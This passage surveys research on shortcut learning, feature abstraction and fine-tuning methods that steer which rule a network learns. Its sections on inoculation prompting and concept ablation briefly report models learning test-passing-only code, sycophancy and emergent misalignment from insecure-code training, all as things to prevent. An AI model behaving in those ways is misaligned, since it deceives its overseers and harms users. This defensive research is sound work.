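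A second experiment, by Jain and colleagues, comes closer to that case. They pretrained language models to write short, simple stories with requested features such as a plot twist, then fine-tuned them not to write twists. After 30 steps of retraining to write twists again, between 44% and 88% of the models' stories contained one, depending on the fine-tuning method, compared with 31% for a model that had seen no twists in pretraining. Some of the difference arose because fine-tuning had not fully stopped the models from writing twists. At the start of retraining, between 12% and 69% of their stories still contained one.

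### Which layers the shortcut changes

In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) examine how much each layer contributes to the errors that a shortcut causes. They describe later layers as forgetting the intended concept, which seems to contradict the results of last-layer retraining.

The researchers start with two networks of the same design. They train one on clean data, such as photographs of birds on random backgrounds, and the other on skewed data, in which they have replaced 127 of every 128 clean images with ones that fit the shortcut. They then test both networks on clean images. On Waterbirds, a pretrained ResNet-18 had an error rate of 2.1% after clean training and 18.2% after skewed training, so the shortcut added 16.1 percentage points.

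Tsoy and Konstantinov then build mixed networks, in which the earlier layers learn from one kind of data and the later layers from the other. The layers train at the same time so that the later ones can adapt to the earlier ones. They define two measures for the earlier layers:

encoding = error with all layers skewed − error with earlier layers clean and later layers skewed

forgetting = error with earlier layers skewed and later layers clean − error with all layers clean

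Encoding measures how much the earlier layers bias the later ones towards the shortcut. Forgetting measures the errors that remain when the later layers learn from clean data but use features learned from skewed data.

By moving the boundary one block of layers at a time, the researchers found how much each block adds. For ResNet-18, the contributions as a percentage of the extra error were:

| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Last layer |
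|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding: watermark | 2.4 | 10.5 | 26.1 | 45.6 | 15.7 | 0.1 |
| Encoding: Waterbirds | 6.7 | 11.7 | 18.9 | 27.2 | 35.4 | 0.4 |
| Encoding: CelebA | 0.7 | −3.2 | 9.2 | 23.0 | 64.5 | 6.2 |
| Forgetting: watermark | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 19.3 | 76.1 |
| Forgetting: Waterbirds | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 28.6 | 67.0 |
| Forgetting: CelebA | −0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 15.9 | 80.2 |

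In the watermark task, the shortcut was a digit blended strongly into the corner of each CIFAR-10 image, chosen to match the image's class.

Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that networks first encode the shortcut and then gradually forget the intended concept. This order holds in general, but the networks encoded the watermark, a digit in a corner, mostly in the middle blocks and gender in CelebA mostly in the fifth block, perhaps because gender is more abstract.

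The forgetting figures agree with the last-layer retraining results more closely than the word "forgetting" suggests. Across the four network designs and three datasets, between 67% and 88% of the forgetting was in the last layer. That layer only combines the features it receives, so "forgetting" there means giving the intended concept too little weight. Training only ResNet-18's last layer on clean Waterbirds images removed two thirds of the extra error. The remaining third, about 5 percentage points, is a better estimate of how skewed training affected the earlier layers.

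The paper's results also allow a comparison between two strengths of shortcut. DeiT-Ti, a small vision transformer, had 5.2 points of extra error on the watermark task when 15 of every 16 images had been replaced, and 14.1 points with 127 of every 128. Multiplying these totals by the shares for each layer gives the following split:

| Images replaced | Extra error from the last layer | Extra error from earlier layers |
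|---|---|---|
| 15 of 16 | 3.3 points | 1.9 points |
| 127 of 128 | 11.4 points | 2.7 points |

As the shortcut became more reliable, the extra error from the last layer more than tripled, while the extra error from the earlier layers grew by less than half.

However, the last layer does not cause the shortcut on its own. When ResNet-18's earlier layers were trained on clean Waterbirds images and only the last layer was trained on skewed ones, almost none of the extra error appeared. Clean training had probably made the bird more prominent than the background in the activations, so the linear last layer relied on the bird even when trained on skewed images. The same effect may explain why, in the chest X-ray experiments, freezing the earlier layers worked best after pretraining on a task without the shortcut.

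### When the intended concept survives

Pretraining partly explains why the Waterbirds networks kept useful features while Hermann and Lampinen's networks suppressed them. It cannot be the whole explanation, because Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from random weights. The top half of each image in those experiments showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which was an easy shortcut. The bottom half showed the intended concept, which was 7 or 9 in one dataset, coat or dress in another, and car or truck in the third.

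When the two halves matched in every training image, the networks followed the top half completely and had a worst-group accuracy of 0% in all three datasets. A linear probe trained on balanced data could still recover the bottom half with high accuracy for the digits and the clothes, but not for the cars and trucks, which are much harder to tell apart than a 0 and a 1. When just 1% of the training images had halves that did not match, the probe recovered the bottom half in all three datasets almost as accurately as a network trained on the bottom half alone.

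A network trained from scratch on fully confounded data can still learn the intended concept if that concept is not too much harder to learn than the shortcut, and a few counterexamples make this much more likely. Kirichenko and colleagues accept Hermann and Lampinen's finding that networks sometimes suppress predictive features, but argue that they usually do not in practical tasks.

A pretrained network is more likely to retain the concept if pretraining included many examples of it and fine-tuning uses a low learning rate. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, the old ability became harder to detect inside the network when the learning rate was higher and the network had little experience of the new task. In Kumar and colleagues' theory, a new last layer with random weights is another risk, because the earlier layers change while the last one is still learning.

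These conditions favour the company, because its language model has probably seen a great deal of code and prose in several languages. To check whether fine-tuning has damaged the code feature, the company can use passages from all four cells to train a new last layer on the pretrained model and another on the fine-tuned classifier. If both layers do equally well, the feature is still readable and the fault lies mainly in how the classifier uses it. If the layer on the fine-tuned classifier does clearly worse, fine-tuning has damaged the feature itself, and the company would do better to start again from the pretrained model.

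## What generalising to new combinations says about abstraction

A probe trained on all four cells can distinguish code from prose even if the network encodes the difference one way in Spanish and another in English. Abstraction is a stricter requirement, because the network must encode a feature the same way whatever the values of the other features. If the company's network represents code abstractly, a probe trained to recognise code only on English passages should also work on Spanish ones.

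A network can handle new combinations of features without having learned the underlying concept, and it can fail on them even if it has learned it. A small geometric example helps to explain why.

### A feature as a consistent shift

*Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks* (Ito, Klinger and colleagues, 2022) describes an abstract feature as one that shifts the activations by the same amount in the same direction in every context. The idea comes from a 2020 study of the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex by Bernardi and colleagues. If the company's network represented the difference between prose and code this way, going from prose to code would add the same vector to the activations in Spanish as in English, so the mean activations for the four combinations of language and format would form a parallelogram.

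Cross-condition generalisation tests for this property. The researcher leaves the network unchanged, trains a linear probe to separate code from prose in English passages, and measures the probe's accuracy on Spanish passages. Language does not vary in the training data, so the probe cannot learn it as a shortcut. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2024) gives the example of a decoder that has learned to tell ripe bananas from unripe ones and can then do the same for mangoes.

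Suppose that two numbers describe the activations for each passage, and that the four cells have one of these two sets of means:

| Cell | Parallelogram | One point displaced |
|---|---|---|
| English prose | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| English code | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Spanish prose | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Spanish code | (3, 2) | (5, 0) |

A probe trained on the two English cells puts its boundary halfway between them, so it labels a passage "code" when the second number is above 1. In the parallelogram, this rule also labels both Spanish cells correctly. In the other arrangement, it labels Spanish code "prose", and its accuracy on Spanish passages falls to 50%.

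A probe trained on all four cells would classify them perfectly in both arrangements. With the displaced point, for example, it could output "code" whenever 2x + 5y is above 8. High accuracy from an ordinary probe is therefore not evidence that a feature is abstract.

Bernardi and colleagues also proposed a direct measure of the geometry, the parallelism score. It is the cosine of the angle between the shifts a feature causes in two contexts, averaged over pairs of contexts. In the parallelogram, the shift from prose to code is (0, 2) in both languages, so the score is 1. With the displaced point, the shift is (0, 2) in English and (2, 0) in Spanish. These are perpendicular, so the score is 0.

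The two measures can disagree. If Spanish text also raised the second number by 1.5, the four points would still form a parallelogram, but the English-trained probe would label all Spanish passages "code". It would still score Spanish code higher than Spanish prose, but its boundary would be in the wrong place. Vafidis and colleagues therefore require an abstract representation to encode different features in roughly perpendicular directions. A network can also pass the probe test when the points don't form a parallelogram. If Spanish code were at (6, 1.5) and the other points stayed as in the table, the probe would make no mistakes, although the parallelism score would be only about 0.45.

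Ito and colleagues measured parallelism in people and in small networks, using 64 tasks that each combined a logical, a sensory and a motor rule. Networks pretrained on single rules or pairs of rules had higher parallelism scores than those without pretraining. During pretraining, these scores were highly correlated with accuracy on the full three-rule tasks, which the networks had not yet trained on. This fits the idea that abstract representations help with new combinations, but pretraining also taught the networks the rules, so the correlation does not show that parallelism caused the improvement. Knowing the single rules alone raised accuracy only to 31.5%, compared with 25% for guessing.

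The human participants were right on 84% of trials with new combinations. However, the average parallelism scores were only 0.15 to 0.29 in the brain regions where parallelism was statistically significant. Brain scans are noisy, so these scores are hard to compare with the ideal value of 1.

### Training on many tasks

Vafidis and colleagues argue that a network trained on enough different tasks at once has to develop an abstract representation. In their experiments, each example was a point with D hidden coordinates, such as a position on a plane when D is 2. A fixed random network scrambled noisy observations of the point, and the trained network had to answer several yes-or-no questions about it. Each question was about which side of a particular line the point lay on, or which side of a flat boundary when D was greater than 2.

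Because the observations are noisy, the best possible answer is a probability. It is near 50% for a point close to the line and near 0% or 100% for a distant one, so it reveals how far away the point is:

estimated distance from the line = (σ / √t) × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the size of the noise, t is the number of observations and p is the probability of a "yes". Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

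Suppose σ / √t is 0.1. If the network gives a probability of 84% that the first coordinate is above 0.1, its estimate of that coordinate is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. If it gives a probability of 16% that the second coordinate is above 0, its estimate of that coordinate is −0.1, which puts the point at (0.2, −0.1). A network that answers both questions as well as possible must therefore contain the coordinates, even though it never has to output them. Its last step turns a weighted sum of activations into a probability, so a linear probe can approximately recover the coordinates.

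The theorem requires at least as many tasks as hidden coordinates, and the tasks' boundaries must together depend on every direction in the hidden space. The network's answers must be the best possible, and the observations must be noisy. Without noise, the right answer is yes or no however far the point is from the boundary, so it contains no information about distance. The theorem guarantees perpendicular directions for the different coordinates only when there are many more tasks than coordinates.

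To test this, Vafidis and colleagues trained recurrent networks on points in a plane, then trained a linear decoder on three quadrants to recover the coordinates and tested it on the fourth. Across five networks, the median r² (the share of the variation that the decoder explained) was 0.96, compared with 0.97 when the decoder was trained on all four quadrants. With more hidden coordinates, the networks generalised poorly when there were fewer tasks than coordinates and better when there were at least as many. Small transformers generalised almost perfectly once the number of tasks matched the number of coordinates, while recurrent networks often needed more tasks. Adding noise during training reduced the number of tasks needed, and three tasks with more noise could match twelve with less.

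However, only the decoder lacked examples from the fourth quadrant. The network had trained on points from the whole plane, so an r² of 0.96 shows that varied training gave the coordinates a consistent geometry, but not that the network can extend this geometry to combinations missing from its own training. The tasks in the main experiments were also simple functions of the hidden coordinates. Vafidis and colleagues argue that any training that makes a network good at enough tasks, including pretraining without labels, would have the same effect, but they tested only supervised tasks. Pretraining on text may produce abstract representations of language and code for the same reason, if predicting the next word depends on both in enough different ways.

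*Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning* (Gutheil, Hitzginger and Legenstein, 2026) proves a related result for features with separate categories, such as shapes and colours. The proof concerns a network with a layer divided into groups of units, where only the most active unit in each group passes on a signal. If the network solves enough different tasks perfectly, and its groups match the number of features and categories, each group must represent exactly one feature. It is enough to have as many independent tasks as there are categories in total, which is 25 for five features with five categories each.

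Such networks were hard to train. With 30 tasks, three of five runs solved every task perfectly, and all three developed the predicted representation. With 20 tasks, three of five runs also reached perfect performance, but no run did with fewer than 20.

Gutheil and colleagues then ran a version of the cross-condition test. They trained new classifiers on examples in which one irrelevant feature always had the same value, and tested them on examples with other values of that feature. A classifier trained on the winner-take-all layer had an AUROC of 0.999 on the new examples, compared with 0.864 for one trained on the scrambled input. The learned representation was therefore better than the scrambled input for this test, but the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the winner-take-all layer, because a network trained on the same tasks without that layer might also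 have done well.

### Adding new cities to a learned map

A network's consistent representation of familiar material may not extend to material first introduced in fine-tuning. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, examined this with transformers that answered questions about 5,075 real cities, each identified in the input only by a code number. Seven kinds of question covered geometric facts, such as the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three. A transformer trained on all seven developed activations that resembled a world map, although its training data never included coordinates.

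Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic and fine-tuned the transformer on questions about them. The fine-tuning data mostly covered one kind of question, with some of the original data and a few examples of every kind mixed in. After fine-tuning on angles, the transformer could also use the new cities in the other kinds of question, but after fine-tuning on distances it could use them only for distances.

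Distance questions also did harm when combined with other types. Park fine-tuned the network on each of the 21 pairs of question types and compared the result with the better of the two types on its own. Every pair that did clearly worse than this standard included distance. To see where the network had placed the new cities, Park trained a linear probe to read coordinates from 4,000 of the original cities and applied it to the new ones. The errors were nearly ten times as large when the fine-tuning data included distance questions. A network that had the same cities in its pretraining data placed them as accurately as any others, so their location in the middle of an ocean was not the cause.

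The activations of networks trained only on distances differed most from those of networks trained on other questions, which suggests that such a difference might be a warning sign. But only one of the seven tasks caused this harm, the networks were small, and Park describes the findings as correlational. The findings still show that a network can use a shared map to answer questions while fine-tuning stores new items elsewhere. For example, if the company fine-tuned its model on an unfamiliar programming language, the model's existing representation of code might not automatically extend to that language.

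### How abstract inputs can still lead to failure

*When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) studies models whose input already separates the features cleanly. Its theory covers kernel models, in which training adjusts only a linear readout of fixed features, and very wide networks whose neural tangent kernel stays constant during training.

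Inputs are called compositionally structured if the similarity between any two depends only on how many components they share. Spanish code would then be exactly as similar to English code as to Spanish prose, which each share one component with it, so neither feature would have the advantage of a longer vector.

For inputs with two components, a and b, they prove that the model's output has the form

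combination seen in training: f₁(a) + f₂(b) + f₁₂(a, b)

new combination: f₁(a) + f₂(b)

The term f₁₂ lets the model memorise any training set. It contributes nothing to the output for a new combination, where the model can only sum one value per component.

This rules out some tasks altogether. Suppose that the model has to say whether two items belong to the same group. A and C belong to one group, D and F to the other, and the pairs A–C, D–F, A–F and D–C are all absent from training. Other training pairs may imply the answers, as when A matches B and B matches C. The outputs should be positive for the first two pairs and negative for the last two. But

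[f₁(A) + f₂(C)] + [f₁(D) + f₂(F)] = [f₁(A) + f₂(F)] + [f₁(D) + f₂(C)]

because both sides contain the same four terms. Two positive numbers cannot have the same sum as two negative ones, so no choice of values gives four correct answers.

Even when adding is the right method, the model may do it badly. In the symbolic addition task, each item has a hidden value from −4 to 4, and the model has to add the values of two items. In one version, every training pair includes the item whose value is 0. The model fits these pairs perfectly but gives sums that are too small for new pairs. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak.

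The size of the error depends on how the fixed features represent the items. Let S be the share of the representation that encodes each single item. The remaining share, 1 − 2S, encodes the particular pair. If p is the number of items that appear in training with every possible partner, the output for a new pair is the true sum multiplied by

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

With S = 0.4 and p = 1, m is two thirds, so the model gives about 4.7 for 3 + 4. With p = 3, it gives 6.

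The leak arises because gradient descent from zero weights finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, which divides the prediction among all the useful features. To learn that 0 + 4 is 4, the model uses both the feature for the item worth 4 and the feature for that particular pair. When S is 0.4, these contribute in the ratio 0.4 to 0.2. A new pair lacks the second contribution, so a third of the value is missing.

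There is no leak if S is 0.5, because the features then encode only single items. Nonlinear layers usually create some features for combinations, even when the original input has none. The parallelism score of the resulting representation is S / (1 − S), which is also two thirds when S is 0.4. In an infinitely deep network with random weights and ReLU units, only the features for whole combinations remain, and the model becomes a look-up table.

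Lippl and Stachenfeld found similar errors in ordinary image networks trained to add values assigned to pictures. The networks' sums for new pairs were too small by a roughly constant factor, and larger training sets reduced the error, as the formula predicts. This error alone would not reverse a label such as "code" or "prose", because multiplying a score by a positive number does not change its sign.

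A shortcut can reverse the label. The context-dependence task has two features and a context that determines which of them matters. Each feature has six values, divided into category 1 and category 2. In context 1 the answer is the category of the first feature, and in context 2 it is the category of the second. The hardest version leaves out every example with these categories:

| First feature | Second feature | Answer in context 1 | Answer in context 2 | In training |
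|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | yes |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | no |

Leaving out the last row makes the context a useful clue. A model that always answers 1 in context 1 and 2 in context 2 is right on two thirds of the training examples but wrong on every held-out example. The kernel models scored either 0% or 100% on the held-out examples, depending on how strongly their features encoded pairs of components. Those that scored 0% relied on the context and memorised the training examples that didn't fit it.

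When the training set included some examples from the last row, the context predicted at most 9/16 of the answers, and many more kernel models succeeded. Deep image networks followed the same pattern, scoring above chance on the easier versions and below chance on the hardest.

In this failure, unlike the company's, a third of the training examples contradicted the shortcut. The inputs encoded the components separately and the correct rule fitted all the data, but the models still combined a shortcut with memorisation.

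### Success without the intended abstraction

The kernel models that solved the context task needed only the equivalent of a table with one entry for each pairing of a context with a feature value, rather than a general rule such as "use the feature that the context selects". With two contexts and twelve feature values, the table has 24 entries, which are zero where the context makes the feature irrelevant. All 24 pairings occurred in training, so adding the relevant entries gives the right answer for any new pair of features. The table would have no entry for a context and a feature value that had never appeared together. Lippl and Stachenfeld describe a version of the task that requires such entries, and kernel models cannot solve it.

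Learning a relation between objects is a harder test of abstraction because the relation is not a property of either object. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) trained image networks to judge whether two objects in a picture were identical. They used four kinds of object: outlined squiggles, handwritten characters, coloured and textured shapes, and photographs of real things.

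Networks trained from random weights on squiggles could not judge new squiggles better than chance. CLIP's vision transformer, fine-tuned on the same squiggles, averaged 97.8% on the other three kinds of object. This figure uses the median of five runs for each kind, and one of the five did much worse. The ability came partly from pretraining, since linear probes on CLIP's original activations already scored 80% to 100% on new objects of the kind they were trained on.

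The choice of fine-tuning images made a large difference. When fine-tuned on coloured shapes, the same transformer averaged only 68.5% on the other kinds of object, doing well on photographs but poorly on squiggles and characters. In the coloured set, identical objects matched in shape, colour and texture, while different objects differed in all three. This confounded the three features, so a network could judge sameness by any of them.

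Tartaglini and colleagues separated the features by testing pairs with the same colour and texture but different shapes. The transformer fine-tuned on coloured shapes classified 88.8% of these pairs as "same". A transformer fine-tuned on shapes masked in grey, so that only shape could distinguish them, classified 98.2% of the pairs as "different". Photographs of different objects usually differ in colour and texture too, so a network that ignored shape could still do well on them. The first network's good performance on photographs therefore had not shown that it compared whole objects.

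The success with squiggles is better evidence that the network learned an abstract relation, because it carried over to objects with colours and textures that the fine-tuning set lacked. This does not contradict the kernel theory, because a network can compare two pictures by their appearance, while the theory treats items as arbitrary symbols whose appearance doesn't show whether they belong to the same group.

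Sometimes a new test combination is equivalent to one in the training data. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained transformers to apply sequences of simple functions to strings of letters, then tested them on sequences not in the training data. One function sorts the letters, and another returns the most frequent letter. Applying them in either order gives the same result, because sorting doesn't change which letter is most frequent and a single letter needs no sorting. A network trained on one order can therefore get the other right without combining anything new.

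Networks trained only on final answers succeeded mostly because many new sequences of functions had the same effect as sequences in training. When the functions were random letter substitutions, so that practically no two sequences had the same effect, these networks scored 0% on new sequences of every length from two to six. With functions such as sorting, accuracy was 4% when none of the test sequences had an equivalent in training and 70% when all did.

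The definition of "equivalent" also mattered. Pruthi and colleagues counted two sequences as equivalent if they gave the same output for at least 1% of inputs. When they required agreement on 95% of inputs, accuracy on supposedly unrelated sequences rose from 4% to 84%, because many partly equivalent sequences remained on both sides of the split.

Transformers that were also trained on the intermediate results did much better, handling new sequences of random substitutions almost perfectly when the test sequences were as long as the training ones. These transformers mainly needed coverage, meaning that each function had to appear in training in the same positions, and next to the same functions, as in the test. In both kinds of transformer, accuracy fell steadily as the frequencies of functions in each position diverged between training and testing. The company's dataset, with its two empty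 cells, is like an extreme lack of coverage.

Pruthi and colleagues found a similar effect when they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict the output of real programs. Accuracy rose substantially when the fine-tuning data included other programs that did the same job as the test programs, and only slightly when it did not. The effect remained when they replaced the function names with random strings. Real programs differ in many ways, so the researchers do not claim that the equivalence between programs was the only cause. Their controlled experiments cover only sequences of functions.

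### Failure with the abstraction in place

The parallelogram from the four-point example also shows that a classifier can fail on new combinations even when the underlying representation is abstract. Its representation of code is perfectly abstract, but language shifts the activations further than code does. As in the class-mean calculation, a code classifier trained on only Spanish code and English prose would therefore get both conflict cells, English code and Spanish prose, wrong.

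An abstract representation lets a classifier apply a feature in new settings, but the classifier still needs training data to identify which feature to use. Even in the missing-cell test, where the training data favour the intended feature, classifiers in the feature-strength study tended to fail when the shortcut was much stronger.

A network may also contain an abstraction that fine-tuning bypassed. Park's transformer, for example, kept its map of the original cities but placed new cities outside it. Similarly, a network can learn each function correctly but fail to apply it in a position that its training data didn't cover.

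The company can distinguish some of these cases by running the conflict test and the cross-condition test on the same fine-tuned classifier. If the classifier labels English code as "prose" but a probe trained only on English passages recognises code in Spanish, the network represents code consistently in both languages, but its final answer depends on language. The company should also train a probe on Spanish passages and test it on English ones, because a misplaced boundary can make transfer look worse in one direction than in the other.

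If both probes fail, a third probe trained on all four cells shows whether the information is present at all. If it succeeds, the layer represents code in a way that depends on language, as in the arrangement with the displaced point. This pattern would be better evidence against an abstract representation than errors in the conflict cells, because the first two probes' training data left no doubt about which feature to learn. As with any linear probe, the result would apply only to linear encoding in that layer.

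## Attempts to change which feature is learned

Probes and conflict tests describe a network after fine-tuning. To find out why it learned one rule instead of another, researchers can change one part of the training and repeat the test. If the rule changes, that part helped to determine it. Most of these experiments aim to prevent shortcuts, but they also give evidence about what causes a shortcut and where it is in the network.

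The methods differ in what someone has to know beforehand. Some need counterexamples, others need a description of the unwanted feature, and two methods from 2026 are meant to need neither.

### Counterexamples

Counterexamples are the most direct remedy. They made most of the RoBERTa networks rely more on grammar and often corrected classifiers that had followed the stronger of two text features. Altered instructions had a similar effect on robots. Retraining only the last layer on balanced examples showed that much of the shortcut comes from how that layer weights its inputs.

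Adding counterexamples to the training data ends perfect confounding, so this method cannot work while the data remains perfectly confounded. The company would need some correctly labelled English code or Spanish prose, but it would not need to know that language was the problem. A varied sample of passages from other sources, labelled by someone who knew what the company wanted, would probably include some of both.

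### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting changes the training prompts but not the answers. During fine-tuning, each prompt includes an instruction to show the unwanted trait. The developer removes this instruction at test time. Two teams tested the idea independently, in papers that share the main title *Inoculation Prompting*. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) studied traits such as the language of a reply. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) studied faults that models can learn from flawed training data, such as writing code that passes only the tests provided.

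In one experiment, Tan and colleagues used a language model to rewrite answers to school mathematics problems in Spanish and in capital letters. Every training answer had both traits, so nothing in the data indicated which one the developer wanted. The researchers fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 of these answers with three different prompts. They then tested each copy with two prompts that mentioned neither trait and counted how often its answers showed one trait without the other. The figures are percentages of answers.

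| Prompt during fine-tuning | English capitals, standard test prompt | Spanish without capitals, standard test prompt | English capitals, test prompt asking for brevity | Spanish without capitals, test prompt asking for brevity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Asks for Spanish | 35 | 4 | 75 | 0 |
| Asks for capitals | 0 | 100 | 0 | 96 |

The training answers were the same in all three cases, so the prompt caused the difference. Inoculation separated the two traits less completely when it targeted Spanish than when it targeted capitals. With the standard test prompt, 61% of the answers from the model inoculated against Spanish had either both traits or neither. The researchers had first run the experiment on GPT-4.1, where inoculation against Spanish also made the model use capitals less often, and they could not explain why.

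Wichers and colleagues ran a test on restaurant reviews that is closer to the company's classifier. They trained Llama 3 8B to predict a review's score from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always scored 3 or 4, and the others always scored 0, 1 or 2. They reversed this correlation in the test data. Their best inoculation prompt, which described the link between ambiance and high scores, recovered most of the accuracy lost through the biased training. Prompts that named food or shoe size instead of ambiance did much worse, so the benefit did not come merely from using different prompts in training and testing.

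Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising, so fine-tuning has to change the model less. For example, an instruction to speak Spanish might raise the probability of a Spanish word from 1% under a neutral prompt to 95%. With cross-entropy loss, the training signal on the word's score is 1 minus its probability, so the signal falls from 0.99 to 0.05. The instruction does little to make capitals more likely, so the signal for capitals stays strong.

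Another of their experiments supports this account. They taught Qwen that a persona called Bob speaks Spanish, then fine-tuned it on the Spanish answers in capitals with the prompt "You are Bob". This prompt worked about as well as naming Spanish directly. A second persona, Alice, whom they had associated with capitals, had a weaker effect. The prompt therefore seems to work through what the model already associates with it, though some associations work better than others.

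Wichers and colleagues put the idea into a formula. If T_data is the level of a trait in the training answers and T_prompted is the level that the original model shows when the prompt asks for it, then

change in the trait under a neutral prompt = k × (T_data − T_prompted)

where k measures how well the effect of training carries over to prompts without the instruction. Suppose that the training answers show a trait at a level of 90 out of 100, and the original model shows it at 10 without the instruction and 80 with it. If k is 1, inoculated training raises the trait from 10 to 20, whereas ordinary fine-tuning would raise it to 90. Wichers and colleagues measured k for 32 combinations of traits and prompts and found that it was consistently close to 1.

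The formula also predicts cases where inoculation fails. When the training answers were both empathetic and playful, asking for playfulness during training also stopped the model from learning empathy, because the original model's playful answers were already more empathetic than its usual ones. Inoculation can therefore separate two traits only to the extent that the original model can show one without the other.

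Another difficulty is that an instruction to label passages by language would account for every label in the company's training set. A model that followed it perfectly would have nearly zero loss from the start and would learn almost nothing about code, so removing the instruction would leave the company with roughly the model it started with. In the Spanish experiment, by contrast, an instruction to speak Spanish does not account for the capitals. In the restaurant reviews, ambiance does not determine whether the score is 3 or 4, so the model still has to learn from the sentiment.

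Users of this method must know the unwanted trait and describe it well. Wichers and colleagues found that prompts which strongly elicited the trait from the original model usually worked best. The correlation was 0.90 for the restaurant reviews but only 0.57 for sycophancy. In one sycophancy prompt, changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" greatly reduced its effect. Preliminary experiments suggested that the protection can weaken with longer training.

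Inoculation does not remove the shortcut from the network. Tan and colleagues could bring inoculated traits back fairly easily with other test prompts. The restaurant model likewise relied more on ambiance when instructed to in the test prompt. Fine-tuning had probably tied the trait to a particular context, so the trait no longer appeared by default.

### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) blocks the unwanted concept in the model's activations instead of naming it in the prompt. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) presented an early version, *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation*, at a workshop. A post on the full version, *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, describes three steps.

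The first step is to find directions in the activations that stand for unwanted concepts. Researchers can use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which ordinary fine-tuning changed the activations most. Or they can use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. They then read texts that score highly on each direction or component and choose the ones that represent something the model should not use.

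The second step is to fine-tune the model with these directions projected out. If h is the list of activations at some layer and v is an unwanted direction of length 1, the projection is

h′ = h − (v · h)v

It removes the part of h that lies along v and leaves the rest unchanged. To remove several unwanted directions, the formula is h′ = h − VVᵀh, where the columns of V have length 1, are perpendicular to one another and span those directions. The later layers receive h′ instead of h, and no gradient passes back through the removed directions.

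The third step is to run the fine-tuned model normally, without the projection.

The class-mean calculation shows why this could work for the company. The first number represents language and the second represents kind of text. Spanish code was at (3, 2) and English prose at (−3, −2). The ordinary classifier had weights of (6, 4) and sorted both conflict cells by language. Projecting out v = (1, 0) moves the two training cells to (0, 2) and (0, −2), so the classifier's weights become (0, 4). After training, the company removes the projection. Spanish prose, at (3, −2), then scores −8, and English code, at (−3, 2), scores 8. Both labels are correct, although the classifier was trained only on Spanish code and English prose.

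This example assumes that the classifier starts with no weight on language. Training with the projection cannot remove an existing weight, so a model that relied on language before fine-tuning might rely on it again once the projection is removed.

Two of the CAFT experiments used perfectly confounded training sets. In the first, a model had to complete sentences with the grammatically correct pronoun, but a correlation between gender and profession also predicted that pronoun throughout training. In the second, each prompt contained two multiple-choice questions on different topics, such as sports and sentiment, and the model had to learn to ignore one of them. Both experiments reversed the correlation in the test data.

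In the workshop version, Casademunt and colleagues eliminated the model's reliance on the gender correlation by blocking components from a sparse autoencoder. This method also succeeded in 10 of the 16 scenarios with two questions. In the full version, accuracy on the reversed data rose from near 0% to near 100% in some cases. Ordinary fine-tuning had failed in most but not all of the two-question settings, so the successes need to be compared with that baseline. One failed attempt paired a question about subject–verb agreement with one about pronouns, and the researchers had trouble finding directions that separated these closely related grammatical concepts.

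Because the training examples stayed the same, the successes are strong evidence that the blocked directions helped determine which rule the model learned. They also show that the model could learn the intended rule from the remaining activations.

The third experiment concerned emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. The 2026 conference version, also called *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, reports that CAFT reduced misaligned answers tenfold without making the model worse at the training task. Blocking directions found by PCA reduced them 18-fold in a Qwen model and sixfold in a Mistral model. Training on fewer examples of insecure code did not reproduce the result, and blocking random directions reduced misalignment less than blocking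 the ones the researchers chose.

The reason misalignment fell is less clear. A commenter on the post pointed out that setting a direction to zero might itself push the model towards misaligned behaviour during training. CAFT would then work much like an inoculation prompt, by supplying the unwanted trait so that the model did not have to learn it. The projection both changes the activations and blocks gradients, and the researchers tested these effects separately. In one model, changing only the activations worked almost as well as CAFT. In the other, this did not reduce misalignment at all, but blocking only the gradients produced most of the benefit. CAFT may therefore have worked for different reasons in the two models.

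CAFT needs no counterexamples and no data from the conditions in which the model will be used, but someone has to recognise an unwanted concept among the directions. Blocking that concept also does not ensure that the model learns the intended one. The model may still learn the shortcut through other directions if the blocked ones do not capture it completely, or it may learn another shortcut that nobody has blocked.

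### Cutting the tail off the fine-tuning update

Sun and Troitskii propose a method that changes neither the data nor the training. They take an ordinary fine-tuned model and subtract the original weights from the new ones. They then split the difference for each weight matrix with a singular value decomposition:

ΔW = W_fine-tuned − W_original = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term responds to inputs along one direction, vᵢ, and changes the output along another, uᵢ. The number σᵢ measures its strength, and the terms are ordered from strongest to weakest. Sun and Troitskii keep only the first k terms and add this shortened update to the original weights.

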